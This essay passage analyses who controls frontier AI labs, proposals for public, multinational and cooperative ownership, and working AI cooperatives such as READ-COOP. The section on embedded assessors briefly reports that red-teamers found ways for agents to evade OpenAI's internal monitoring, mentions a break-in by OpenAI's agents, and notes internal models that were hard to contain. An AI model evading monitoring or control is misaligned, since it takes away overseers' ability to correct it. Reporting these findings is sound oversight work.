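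The founders' share is harder to weaken. Issuing more stock doesn't dilute it, and it lapses only if fewer than three of the seven founders remain at Anthropic for 90 days. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to use it, its votes follow those of the Class A shareholders. Four founders who agree can therefore decide any general vote. Together the seven owned roughly a tenth of Anthropic, or about 240 million ordinary shares each. They have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, but could keep their majority of the votes after doing so.

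The founders and the Trust can also check each other. In June 2026, before Anthropic published its prospectus, the Harvard law professor Jesse Fried said that a supermajority of investors could terminate the Trust and remove its directors, a power he called a useful restraint on the trustees (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). By October the decisive group seems to have changed. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (Business Standard, 2026) had earlier described the employees' shares as tie-breakers on some corporate issues.

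Outside investors bought the shares even though they can block very little. The prospectus warns that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. In December 2024, OpenAI's *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* argued that investors at this scale "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". Anthropic's listing suggests that they will accept a very unusual division of votes if they keep a full claim on future profits. For a cooperative, limiting returns may therefore be a bigger obstacle to raising money than giving the votes to people other than investors.

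These structures do protect the labs from some shareholder pressure. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that Twitter's directors were bound to accept Elon Musk's very high offer even if they thought Musk would police the site unfairly. A public benefit corporation can weigh such concerns against the price. But that freedom also lets the company decide what counts as a public benefit, and the structures still concentrate power. Eight people on the Foundation's board choose all of OpenAI's directors, and seven founders and four trustees choose Anthropic's.

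### Founders and parent companies

Control is simpler at Meta and Alphabet, where no independent foundation or trust appoints directors. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta. Google DeepMind, which builds Google's frontier models, belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, so its managers answer to Alphabet's board.

Founder control has become common. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share. Since 1980, shares in such companies have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years. A founder who can't be outvoted can refuse to release a profitable but dangerous product that shareholders want. But the same founder could also release one over everyone else's objections, and good returns for investors don't show which is more likely.

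### The dismissal of Sam Altman

Only one of these bodies has tried to use its power against a chief executive. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board, which then controlled the business more fully than the Foundation does now, dismissed Altman, reportedly in part over safety concerns. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within days the board reinstated him. The directors most concerned about safety lost their seats, and some prominent safety researchers later left to start competing companies.

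The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but it couldn't run the company without its staff. Fried and Idan Reiter, whose paper Gioino describes, argue that people appointed to guard a company's mission can end up defeating it, which they call the Ben & Jerry's risk. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it let independent directors protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors decided to stop licensing the brand to its Israeli distributor. After boycotts, lawsuits and heavy losses in market value, Unilever did the opposite of what the directors wanted and gave the distributor permanent rights.

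Fried and Reiter have only three examples, including Anthropic, whose Trust has yet to face such a conflict. The outcome in 2023 may also have depended on circumstances such as Microsoft's willingness to hire the whole staff. Fried prefers guardians who know that others can remove them, because they will steer the company but back off if investors strongly object. That would probably avoid another public collapse. But such guardians seem least helpful in the most important case, when a release is both dangerous and very profitable.

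Cooperative ownership would not have solved the problem OpenAI's board faced. If a million members had voted to dismiss Altman, the engineers could still have left for Microsoft, and the members would have owned a model with hardly anyone to run it.

### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI announced in December 2024 that it planned to separate the business from the nonprofit. The nonprofit would have kept some shares but lost control of the business, and would have turned to charity work in fields such as health and education. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions before they agreed not to object. Under these concessions, the Foundation can still appoint the Group's directors and halt a release. OpenAI must also give 21 days' notice of any transaction that would reduce the Foundation's rights, and the attorneys general can hire experts at the company's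 expense to examine it.

Not For Private Gain, which had opposed the original plan, judged the result a substantial improvement, but the public still lost some protections. OpenAI dropped its cap on investors' profits, which would have sent any excess to the nonprofit. It also dropped the nonprofit's right to govern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. In place of the excess profits, the Foundation received its 26 per cent stake, then worth about $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. These holdings give the Foundation, which is responsible for halting dangerous releases, a financial reason to want fast growth.

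This episode is good evidence that outside checks can work on a powerful company, because the attorneys general preserved a veto that OpenAI had planned to abolish. But they had unusual leverage, since OpenAI began as a charity and state attorneys general supervise charities. They have no comparable leverage over Meta, Alphabet or Anthropic. Fried suspects that OpenAI would ask them to change the agreement if its structure got in the way of a stock market listing. They could refuse, and both have said they will keep watching the company.

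### Assessors inside the labs

Outsiders can't use their powers well if they don't know what a lab has built. Asawa and Gonzalez complained in June 2026 that the labs decided which evaluators got access and when, what they could examine, and how much they could publish. By November both companies had partly addressed this.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that in October the company gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access much like that of its own employees. METR had investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but can't veto them. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently within an agreed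 scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

An earlier test at OpenAI shows that such access can expose gaps in a lab's monitoring. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks examining the system that OpenAI used to watch its internal AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that they found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that, when the test began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). Ordinary customers could hardly have found this gap, and members of a cooperative would probably have missed it too unless they had hired someone to look.

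Anthropic compares its assessors to the examiners who work inside large banks. But bank examiners have legal authority, and a bank can't send them away. The labs invited their assessors in, and the assessors can't order a lab to fix a fault or hold back a model. A narrow right to redact is reasonable, since a full account of a security flaw could help a thief. Delays are more worrying if the danger is urgent, because the public might learn of it only after the release. A law that guaranteed access and limited delays to a set time would address much of this criticism without changing who owns the labs.

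### Employees as a check

Employees often know about a problem before any assessor does. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop.

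OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. This limits OpenAI's safety committee, whose clearest power is to halt a release, because a company could obey such an order and still use the model for its own research.

Defenders of the labs can cite the report as evidence that employees are raising concerns before a release and that the companies are responding, while critics can object that the public had to learn of such serious doubts from a news outlet. Both points seem fair, and the report doesn't establish whether the employees' doubts will change any decision.

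Employees' record as a check is mixed. Their clearest success was restoring Altman in 2023, which weakened the directors most worried about safety, and many of them had a financial stake in the company's survival. Leaving has had less direct effects. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati left OpenAI to found their own companies, but Gioino notes that neither set up a body that could override investors. Objecting from outside may have achieved more. Former OpenAI employees joined the campaign over the 2025 restructuring, and Not For Private Gain credits them and others with improving the outcome.

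The threat to leave works because the company needs its staff, and that may not last. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. In 2023 OpenAI could not have carried on without its engineers. A lab whose models wrote the code and ran the experiments might keep working after losing most of its staff. The few people it still needed would each have more influence, but managers would find it easier to win over or replace ten people than 700. A single employee could still warn a regulator or a journalist if they could see what the models were doing.

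Voting rights such as those attached to Anthropic's employee shares would not weaken in the same way, because they don't depend on how hard the holders are to replace. But they are tied to employment, so if AI replaced most of a lab's workforce, the remaining voters could be a small group whom the managers had chosen to keep. A worker cooperative, unlike a cooperative of users, would face a similar danger because its membership would shrink with its workforce.

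## The case for public, multinational or shareholder ownership

Cooperatives are one of several ways to extend ownership of AI beyond today's founders and investors. A state could take shares in the labs or nationalize them, and several states could build a lab together. Companies could offer shares to buyers worldwide. Under a more unusual scheme called partial common ownership, a lab would set a price for its model, pay a yearly fee based on that price, and have to give up the model to any approved buyer who paid that price.

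| Proposal | Who votes | Who gets the income | Who holds the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public fund with half the shares | Seven appointed commissioners, alongside the other shareholders | The public and the other shareholders, half each | The companies |
| Nationalisation | Officials, under the supervision of Congress | The state, if there is a profit | Public laboratories, and whoever runs the models for them |
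| Partnership of several states | Member governments, by rules they have yet to agree | Members, perhaps in line with what they put in | Undecided |
| Open global investment | Shareholders, some with many more votes per share | Shareholders, and governments through taxes | The companies |
| Partial common ownership | A public trust, on the limits of use | A public fund receives the fee and the operator keeps the rest | The current operator |

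### A public stake in the labs

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would move half the stock of the largest AI companies into a government-owned investment fund. His reasoning is close to Furendal's argument that training data is a commons.

The companies would pay in new shares instead of cash. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the Treasury, halving its existing shareholders' stake. Under the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, this would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI models, data centres, AI chips or advanced robotics.

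An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the shares and choose the number of directors those shares entitled it to. The president would appoint its seven members from lists submitted by Senate and House leaders. No more than four members could belong to one party, and the president could remove them only for reasons such as neglect of duty. The directors the commission chose could put public safety or workers' welfare ahead of profit without fear of a shareholder lawsuit.

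This would greatly change who controls the labs. With half the votes, the commission could block anything that needed a majority, although it would need another shareholder's support to pass a measure. The rule applies to every class of share, so Anthropic would apparently have to issue the government a second copy of the single share that lets its trust elect most directors. Still, a party holding the White House and both chambers of Congress would choose all seven commissioners, even if three had to come from outside the party.

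The fund's payouts look less certain. A summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. Paying out 5 per cent a year would come to $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American. But the fund would own only shares, and under the bill no payout can force it to sell them. Payouts would therefore depend on dividends, unless the commission chose to sell shares and give up the votes attached to them. Some of the labs lose a great deal of money. Elon Musk's xAI lost $6.4 billion from its operations in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion, according to Fortune (2026), which describes a government stake in such companies as "a bailout in a blazer". The commission could press profitable chipmakers for higher dividends.

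The bill forbids using the fund to rescue a failing AI company. The senator's office says in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the companies would bear the losses if their value fell. That is a fair description of the purchase, since the Treasury would pay nothing for the shares, but families who had come to rely on the payments would still lose money.

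*Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) raises a more serious objection, that public shareholding ties the public interest to corporate profit. A government that sends out cheques based on the labs' value would have a reason not to restrict them. The OpenAI Foundation already has this problem with its 26 per cent stake.

OpenAI has proposed a voluntary fund. According to Fortune (2026), companies would donate shares to a Public Wealth Fund, which could pay citizens directly. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, cites a Financial Times report that Sam Altman has suggested a 5 per cent stake in each leading company. At Senator Sanders's valuation, a stake that size would pay each American roughly $100 a year, and it wouldn't let the government block anything by itself. The proposal's advantage is that the companies might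 agree to it. Sanders's bill is unlikely to become law under the Republicans, according to Mollenkamp (2026), in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*.

### What the pollsters asked

Most Americans seem to support Senator Sanders's proposal to make AI companies give half their stock to "a fund owned by the American public", at least as the polling firm Verasight worded it in June 2026. Half of the 1,690 respondents read that "a Senator" had proposed this, and the other half read the same question with Sanders's name. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) reports 69 per cent support for the anonymous version and 64 per cent for the named one, a gap small enough to be chance. Republican support was 59 per cent without the name and 48 per cent with it, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026).

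Respondents had to choose among four degrees of support and opposition, with no way to say they weren't sure. Three other questions offered a similar option, and 33 to 56 per cent of people chose it. So 69 per cent probably overstates how many had a settled opinion.

The wording also left out the government, the commission and the votes. Support is much lower when polls ask about government ownership. In August 2025, only 23 per cent of voters thought it appropriate for the government to take significant ownership of a private company (Napolitan News Service, *Just 23% Say It Is Appropriate for Government To Take Significant Ownership*, 2025). A July 2026 CNBC poll listed by Opinion Today (2026) also found voters wary of such stakes. Those polls asked about companies in general, so they don't directly contradict Verasight's result. But there is much better evidence that Americans want a share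 of the money than that they want officials to help run the labs.

### Taking over a failed lab

The security technologist Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders go further in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), proposing that the government turn the two companies into public agencies if investors gave up on them. National laboratories would develop the models, and local or regional bodies would run them as a utility, like water or electricity. Schneier and Sanders doubt that the labs can make lasting profits, because frontier models cost a great deal to train, lose their value within months and compete with free models that are only slightly worse.

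Waiting for a collapse would avoid the difficulty of expropriating a powerful company, because a bankrupt lab can't resist much and should be cheap to buy. Its new owners could also drop the race for AGI, work on making AI useful, and stop the two labs from duplicating each other's training runs.

The same condition means that the plan does nothing about a lab that succeeds. Three months after the article appeared, Anthropic raised a record sum from investors. Staffing would also be a problem because Schneier and Sanders want to bring researchers' pay into line with the civil service and let dissatisfied staff leave. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in 2023, and many would presumably leave under this plan if private labs still paid more. The regional utilities would also need copies of the weights to run the models, which would give thieves more sites to attack. But Schneier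 and Sanders want the most important models to be open, and if that includes releasing the weights, there would be little left to steal or control.

### Several states together

Most countries have no leading lab to nationalise. The United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent, according to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025). The paper argues that a middle-sized country can either buy foreign models and risk losing access, or use less AI and fall behind. It proposes that such countries, which it calls "AI bridge powers", build frontier models together.

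Sharing works well for training because a training run costs the same however many people later use the model. The blueprint projects that a leading run will cost about $6.6 billion in 2028. Ten countries could split that at $660 million each, and each would then pay for its own users' inference. They would also need chips, which now come mostly from American companies, and many researchers. Abecassis and colleagues count 87 of the 100 most cited machine learning researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. This count is generous because it includes people who moved to American labs and may not want to return.

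These countries could avoid the expense by using open-weight models, but the blueprint argues that security agencies will probably stop companies from releasing the weights once the models become dangerous enough, and that the gap would then widen. This would also be a problem for any small cooperative that plans to build on other people's open models.

Of the rival plans, the multinational blueprint comes closest to a cooperative, since states that funded and governed the project together would have something very like a consortium cooperative. It calls for appointed leaders who can act quickly under the member states' supervision. But it leaves the founding members to decide whether to run the model centrally, license it, release it openly or combine these options, and it doesn't set out how they would vote. This leaves the most important security decision unsettled, because an open release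 can't be undone.

Abecassis and colleagues expect that members with different interests would struggle to agree to withhold the technology from everyone else. They see this as a benefit because AI would spread more widely than if a single state controlled it. If the model were dangerous, this difficulty in agreeing to withhold it could be a serious drawback.

### Shares for anyone who can afford them

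The philosopher Nick Bostrom prefers a model much closer to the present system. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he proposes that companies go on developing AGI while people, pension funds and governments around the world buy their shares. The host country, most likely the United States, would regulate the companies and promise not to seize them.

Bostrom's main reason is that property law is old and tested, while new institutions might not survive the strain of a sudden advance in AI. Influential people in many countries would own shares and want to protect them. Rival governments could share in the profits and the votes, which might make them a little less desperate to win a race, although Bostrom accepts that this wouldn't currently be enough to make them abandon their own projects. Companies could also start at once, without waiting for a treaty.

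He has several objections to state and treaty projects:

- **A national project** on the model of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, would shut out the 95.8 per cent of people who aren't American. It might not stay under democratic control either. Harry Truman didn't know about the original project until he became president.
- **An international laboratory** like CERN, the European physics centre, would need huge public funding and take a long time to set up. Its staff would come from many countries, perhaps with diplomatic protection, which would make spying hard to prevent.
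- **A treaty consortium** like Intelsat, the satellite network that states owned jointly, would lack private shareholders with a personal interest in resisting seizure. Bostrom grants that governments might find it more legitimate, and that it could spare them American taxes on their share of the profits.

He compares fairness using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. If every American had an equal stake in a national project and nobody else had any, the worldwide figure would be about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership today, so open investment is slightly more equal by this measure.

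This comparison is reasonable for income but poor for control. The richest 1 per cent own almost half of the world's wealth, so a fairly small group of large investors could outvote everyone else. In a truly democratic national project, no citizen would have more than a tiny fraction of the say. Unequal voting rights could make this worse. In Bostrom's illustration, ordinary shares carry one vote each, while special shares, which might go to founders and other key parties, carry 1,000. If special shares made up 1 per cent of the total, their holders would have 91 per cent of the votes. Bostrom would rather see both money and votes widely held, but Anthropic's listing has already given the public a claim on profits with very little influence.

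Owning shares in a lab would also not guarantee access to its models. A French pension fund could own part of an American lab, and the US government could still stop the lab from serving France. Bostrom thinks a host government might well restrict sales.

To deter the host country from seizing a company, Bostrom suggests putting remote switches in the company's data centres. For example, nine countries could each hold a cryptographic key, and the machines would run only while at least four of them kept sending signed messages. Any six countries could then shut the machines down by staying silent, but no single country could. A cooperative could use similar switches so that its members would not depend on an administrator to carry out a vote to stop the model. But the switches would not stop copies of the weights from running elsewhere. Bostrom also suggests keeping weights in several countries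 to make them harder to seize, but that would make them easier to steal.

### The Russian vouchers

Bostrom's shareholders would have to buy their shares. Governments could instead give every citizen some shares, but RadicalxChange argues strongly against this. When Russia privatised state enterprises in the 1990s, it distributed shares to the whole population. Within weeks, well-placed buyers had acquired them cheaply. Corrupt auctions followed, and the policy helped to create an oligarchy. RadicalxChange concludes that a collective body should hold the public's stake and that the stake should be hard to sell.

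Americans today are much richer than Russians were then, and they could look up a listed company's share price, so they probably wouldn't sell for so little. But many would still sell, because the senator's fund would be worth about $20,000 per person, which could do a lot for someone in debt. Even if everyone got a fair price, the votes would end up with whoever wanted to buy them.

This is an argument against tradable shares. It supports a cooperative at least as well as a state fund, because nobody can gain control of a cooperative by buying other members' shares.

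### A model with a standing price

RadicalxChange suggests partial common ownership as a form of public ownership. A lab with a model above a certain level of ability would declare the model's value and pay a yearly fee on that value to a public fund. Any eligible party could take the model by paying the declared value.

Suppose that a model is worth $60 billion to its lab and the fee is 5 per cent.

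| Declared price | Yearly fee | If a buyer takes the model |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $1 billion | The lab loses $40 billion in value |
| $60 billion | $3 billion | The lab neither gains nor loses |
| $100 billion | $5 billion | The lab gains $40 billion, but a buyer is unlikely |

The lab saves $2 billion a year in fees by declaring $20 billion instead of $60 billion, but risks losing $40 billion in a forced sale. Lying is therefore profitable if the chance of a buyer in any year is below 5 per cent, the same rate as the fee. Deterring it requires a real threat of a takeover, but few organisations could raise $20 billion. RadicalxChange replies that a single buyer is enough if it has the money and clear rules. It points to Taiwan, which had a similar system for land from 1954 to 1977 in which only the state could force a sale. But land keeps its value much better than a frontier model,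 so labs would have to declare new prices far more often.

In a fuller version, a public trust would own the model permanently and license it to operators that passed a safety check. Each operator would set a price for its licence, and a rival could buy it at that price.

RadicalxChange sees a serious flaw in this. A farmer who pays the most for a field will usually make good use of it, but the operator who bids the most for a model expects to extract the most revenue from it, which may be exactly what the public wants to restrain. RadicalxChange proposes that democratic bodies first decide which uses to allow, and that operators then bid within those limits. That helps, but the public would be protected mostly by the limits, as it would be under ordinary regulation.

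Custody is also a problem because weights, unlike land, can be copied. An operator that lost its licence might keep a copy, and the trust would find it hard to prove that none remained. The trust could avoid this by keeping the weights on its own machines and letting operators use them remotely, but it would then need most of the skills of a lab.

### Where these plans part from cooperatives

A dividend can give people some power even without a vote, because a household with a second income can afford to turn down bad work. At $1,000 a year, the effect would be slight. The payments might also be unreliable. Alaska's oil fund, which the senator's bill cites as a precedent, paid each resident $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. More importantly, a dividend alone would leave the same few people deciding whether to train or release a model. The senator's commission would change that through its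 votes, but citizens would be two steps removed from those votes. Members of a cooperative would at least elect their board directly.

It is harder to say whether a state would be a safer owner than members. A state can use its intelligence services and vet staff to protect a lab without owning it. Bostrom points out that private American defence contractors work under security clearances, with government employees inside their plants. Better security is therefore a weak reason for nationalisation, and the case for it has to rest mainly on democratic control.

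State ownership removes a check, because a government that owned the lab would be regulating itself. When a company and its regulator are separate, a dangerous project needs the consent of both. A cooperative keeps the owner and the regulator separate. Public trust in a state owner might also change with each election. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that between 2024 and 2026 the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose from 54 to 74 per cent, while among Republicans it fell from 70 to 61 per cent.

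None of the plans represents everyone affected by a frontier model. The American fund would pay Americans and answer to them. A partnership of states would extend representation to the citizens of its member states, through their governments, and open investment would let anyone with savings buy in. A cooperative could take members from any country and give poor and rich members the same vote, but people who never joined would have no more say than they have now.

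Bostrom suggests that charities and other organisations could buy shares for people too poor to invest, and let those people decide democratically how to vote the shares. A cooperative could do this without building a model, because it would need only enough money for the shares. But at a company like Anthropic, its shares would carry very few useful votes.

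## What working AI and data cooperatives have shown

Most of the cooperatives discussed so far exist only on paper, but a few organisations already give members a vote on AI services or on the data behind them. The most developed is READ-COOP in Innsbruck, Austria. It runs Transkribus, an online service that turns pictures of old handwriting into text, and trains and hosts its own models. *The artificial intelligence cooperative* (Terras, Anzinger and colleagues, 2025) reports that a year-long search found no other cooperative that openly did this for outside users.

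Several of the paper's authors work for READ-COOP, including its managing director, and three others are unpaid members of its board. They acknowledge that the cooperative's success may make it an outlier. Their membership and share figures are probably sound, since the cooperative has an independent audit every year. Their view that cooperative ownership helped it succeed is harder to check, because they don't compare it with a similar service under different ownership.

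### How READ-COOP came to own its models

An archivist who uses Transkribus uploads scanned pages, and a model finds the lines of writing and transcribes them. If the model transcribes a particular person's handwriting poorly, the archivist can correct some pages and train a new version on the corrections. The typical model gets about 5 per cent of handwritten characters wrong. By October 2024 the service had processed more than 90 million images.

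Two university-led research projects built the original Transkribus technology between 2013 and 2019 with €10.6 million from the European Union, so members did not pay for its development. When the money ran out, Transkribus had over 20,000 registered users and needed a new source of income. Günter Mühlberger, who led the second project, had suggested a cooperative in his 2015 grant application. He argued that a cooperative charges for its services like any other business but aims to serve its members rather than to maximise profit. Members can sell their shares only at face value, so they can't speculate in them.

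READ-COOP began in July 2019 with 12 founders, among them the University of Innsbruck and Naver Labs Europe, a corporate research laboratory. They chose the European Cooperative Society, a legal form created by EU regulation. Organisations that help academics start companies were less enthusiastic, because they were used to limited companies in which the university holds shares.

The new cooperative, READ-COOP, took over a working service and a collection of corrected transcriptions that would have cost an estimated €2–3 million to recreate. It also had income from large contracts, including work for the national archives of the Netherlands and Finland. The University of Innsbruck provided office space and computing at first, but the cooperative has since moved to its own infrastructure.

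It has also developed new models. In February 2024 it released Dutch Demeter, which it trained on 18 million words from members such as Amsterdam's city archive and the Dutch national archive. The model gets 4.9 per cent of characters wrong on average. Dutch Demeter is good evidence that a cooperative can train a useful specialised model on data its members agree to share.

### Who votes at READ-COOP

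An individual joins by buying one share for €250, which carries one vote, and then pays €62.50 a year. An institution pays €1,000 for four shares and its first vote, plus €250 a year. Every four additional shares give it another vote, up to five votes for €5,000 in total. It may buy more shares, but they carry no votes.

Institutions reach this ceiling by buying shares, whereas the EU regulation bases extra votes on how much business a member does with the cooperative. A rich library can therefore buy somewhat more influence than a poor one, although an individual still gets four times as many votes per euro as either.

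| Type of member, October 2024 | Percentage of members | Percentage of shares |
|---|---|---|
| Private individuals | 45 | 10 |
| Universities | 17 | 19 |
| Libraries | 10 | 21 |
| Archives | 10 | 16 |
| Companies | 6 | 10 |
| Others, such as museums and academies | 12 | 24 |

Under READ-COOP's rules, individuals have roughly 30 per cent of the votes, assuming that each owns a single share. If votes followed shares, as in an ordinary company, they would have 10 per cent. The rules therefore shift power towards people with little capital, but less than giving every member an equal vote would.

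The members vote on statutes, policies and financial matters. Between meetings, a board of two to five directors, at least two of whom must be employees, oversees the business. Members also discuss new features and prices with the staff at monthly online meetings and in a busy chat channel. Much of their influence seems to come through these conversations, but managers don't have to act on them.

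In October 2024 READ-COOP had 227 members, while Transkribus had 235,000 registered accounts, about a thousand for every member. The comparison is rough, because many accounts may be inactive and one member can be a university with hundreds of users. But READ-COOP uses its users' transcriptions to improve its models, and users who haven't bought a share have no vote on how it does so. Users can become members for a fairly modest price, but very few have done so.

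Attendance at the annual general meeting, in person or by proxy, has also fallen as a share of the membership, from 62 per cent in 2020 (34 of 55 members) to 29 per cent in 2025 (75 of 255). Terras and colleagues consider this turnout exceptionally high, citing research on British consumer cooperatives in which at least 95 per cent of members stayed out of governance. READ-COOP looks good by that standard, but a historian who has paid €250 to join probably cares more about the meeting than the average member of a consumer cooperative does.

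### Who pays the bills

Membership fees can't support Transkribus. At the standard rates, 227 members in these proportions would pay less than €40,000 a year in total, while READ-COOP had the equivalent of about 21 full-time employees. Nearly all its income must therefore come from selling transcription. Users get 100 free credits a month and pay for more, and large archives commission whole collections. Members get a discount.

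Relying on customers has kept READ-COOP independent of investors, but it may lead the managers to favour the largest buyers. One member asked whether the cooperative gave priority to national archives or to museums and private users. After several years of rapid hiring, the cooperative has also had to control its costs. A small staff cut in early 2024 lowered personnel costs from 85 to 70 per cent of turnover.

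According to Terras and colleagues, an investor could buy READ-COOP only if every co-owner agreed. That is much stronger protection against demutualisation than the EU regulation requires. It also means the cooperative, if short of cash, has no easy rescue beyond asking members to buy more shares or pay for new kinds of membership.

Competition could cause such a shortage. Terras and colleagues reported that general language models were beginning to read handwriting well, though not yet with the same quality or at the same volume on historical documents. General models have improved quickly since then. READ-COOP's members own the models they use, but ownership won't protect the business if customers can get equally good transcriptions elsewhere for less.

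### A cooperative with closed software

READ-COOP doesn't publish its core software or the weights of its models. Users can export their transcriptions and their own training data in open formats, but they can't export a model to run elsewhere, even one they trained on the platform. Some researchers have criticised this, especially because public money paid for the early work.

READ-COOP defends keeping its models closed partly on commercial grounds. It sells access to them, and argues that a free copy would let a larger company offer the same service and drive it out of business. Another stated concern is that AI companies scrape material from cultural collections, often illegally. A private company would give the same reasons. Democratic ownership has not made READ-COOP more open, and here the members' interest as owners conflicts with the wider public's interest in free access.

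READ-COOP has kept its model weights closed, and only four members had cancelled by October 2024. That is fairly encouraging for anyone worried about the theft of a powerful model.

The cooperative may have less control over its software than this implies. Since 2022, it has offered a version that organisations with sensitive documents can run on their own machines. Any such installation presumably includes at least some of the models, so the cooperative has to rely on contracts or technical locks to prevent copying. This is a reasonable service for an archive with confidential records. Hospitals, banks and governments would probably ask a frontier cooperative for the same service, and providing it would be much more dangerous.

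### What READ-COOP's members think

Terras and colleagues surveyed READ-COOP's members online in September and October 2023 and received 34 replies, from 29 per cent of the private members and 21 per cent of the institutions. None of the authors took part. Over half of those who replied had joined in the cooperative's first 18 months, and 69 per cent had been to a general meeting, although only 40 per cent of all members attended that year's meeting. The survey therefore mostly recorded the views of committed early members.

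The members were generally happy. All but two said membership made them feel "engaged", though only 11 chose "trusted". Around 60 per cent thought a cooperative structure made a technology provider more transparent and more trustworthy, but only 21 per cent thought it made one more effective.

Seven members said they joined partly for the discount, seven to support the service's development, and seven to show their belief in the project. Only three said they wanted to influence its direction. A cooperative can evidently attract members with a good service at a lower price, but people who join for that reason may not pay much attention to its decisions.

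Cost was the main complaint, raised by eight people. Some objected to the closed software or wanted a better explanation of it. Others asked for more information about service faults and how many staff worked in sales rather than development. One felt the members' meetings were sometimes a bit like marketing events. These complaints suggest that even keen members struggled to see how managers set priorities, and a model with more serious risks would give members more to keep track of.

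### Sharing inference instead of training

Nathan Schneider, who co-wrote the proposals in *Shared Code*, started the Inference Cooperative in autumn 2026 with a much smaller aim. Its members share access to open-weight models that other organisations have trained. Schneider explains in *From AI rabbit holes to a warm den* (2026) that inference suits a cooperative because its cost rises with use, so the founders don't need much capital at the start. With existing open-source tools and an AI agent, he had a basic chat service running within a day or two.

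The Inference Cooperative says its dues start at $5 a month and many members choose to pay $15. Everyone gets one vote and the same $15 monthly credit, which they can spend in the chat service or in their own software. People who need more can buy extra credits.

A member who pays $5 and uses the full allowance gets $10 more than they put in. If everyone used the full allowance, dues would have to average at least $15 to cover it, before other costs. The current dues scale therefore depends on some members paying more or using less, and the cooperative expects to change it by joint decision as use grows.

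#### A founder who gave up control

Schneider's first charter gave him all the power, but it required a change once the cooperative had 50 members, which took about a month. Under the new charter, members can adopt policies that bind the general manager, Schneider, and can dismiss him, though they haven't done so.

This is a sensible way to start a cooperative. Somebody had to make quick decisions before there were members to consult, and a commitment to share power at a fixed number of members was clearer than a promise to share it when the time was right. The founder of a larger AI project could make the same commitment, although it would be much harder to honour once the company was worth billions.

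The legal arrangement has a weakness. The cooperative relies on Metagov, a nonprofit research network, as its fiscal sponsor and legal home, and Schneider is also one of Metagov's leaders. If the members dismissed him and he disagreed, they might need help from an organisation he helps to run. There is no sign of such a conflict, but a larger cooperative would be wise to separate the two roles.

#### What the members own

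Ownership of a model consists of six rights. READ-COOP has most of them for its own models, while the Inference Cooperative has only those that concern its service.

| Right | READ-COOP | Inference Cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| To train | Its staff train the main models, and users can train their own versions on the platform | Outside developers train the models |
| To hold the weights | The cooperative holds them, and probably some customers who run the software themselves | Outside providers hold copies, and anyone else can download one |
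| To set rules of use | The cooperative sets them | Members set them for their own service |
| To grant or refuse access | The cooperative controls access | Members control access to their service, but not to the models |
| To shut it down | The cooperative can stop its service | Members can drop a model, which others can go on running |
| To take the income | The cooperative reinvests its profits | Members decide the dues and prices, and pay outside providers for inference |

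Members of the Inference Cooperative can still choose models that run on renewable power or in encrypted enclaves, sealed parts of a computer where even the cooperative's staff can't read the conversation. They can also switch providers if one raises its prices or changes its terms, which makes them less dependent on any single company than ordinary subscribers are.

But these cooperatives depend on developers continuing to release good models for free, and have no say in what those developers train next. Many of the models come from Chinese companies, so a cooperative in America or Europe has even less influence over the people who build them.

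#### Public models and credit unions

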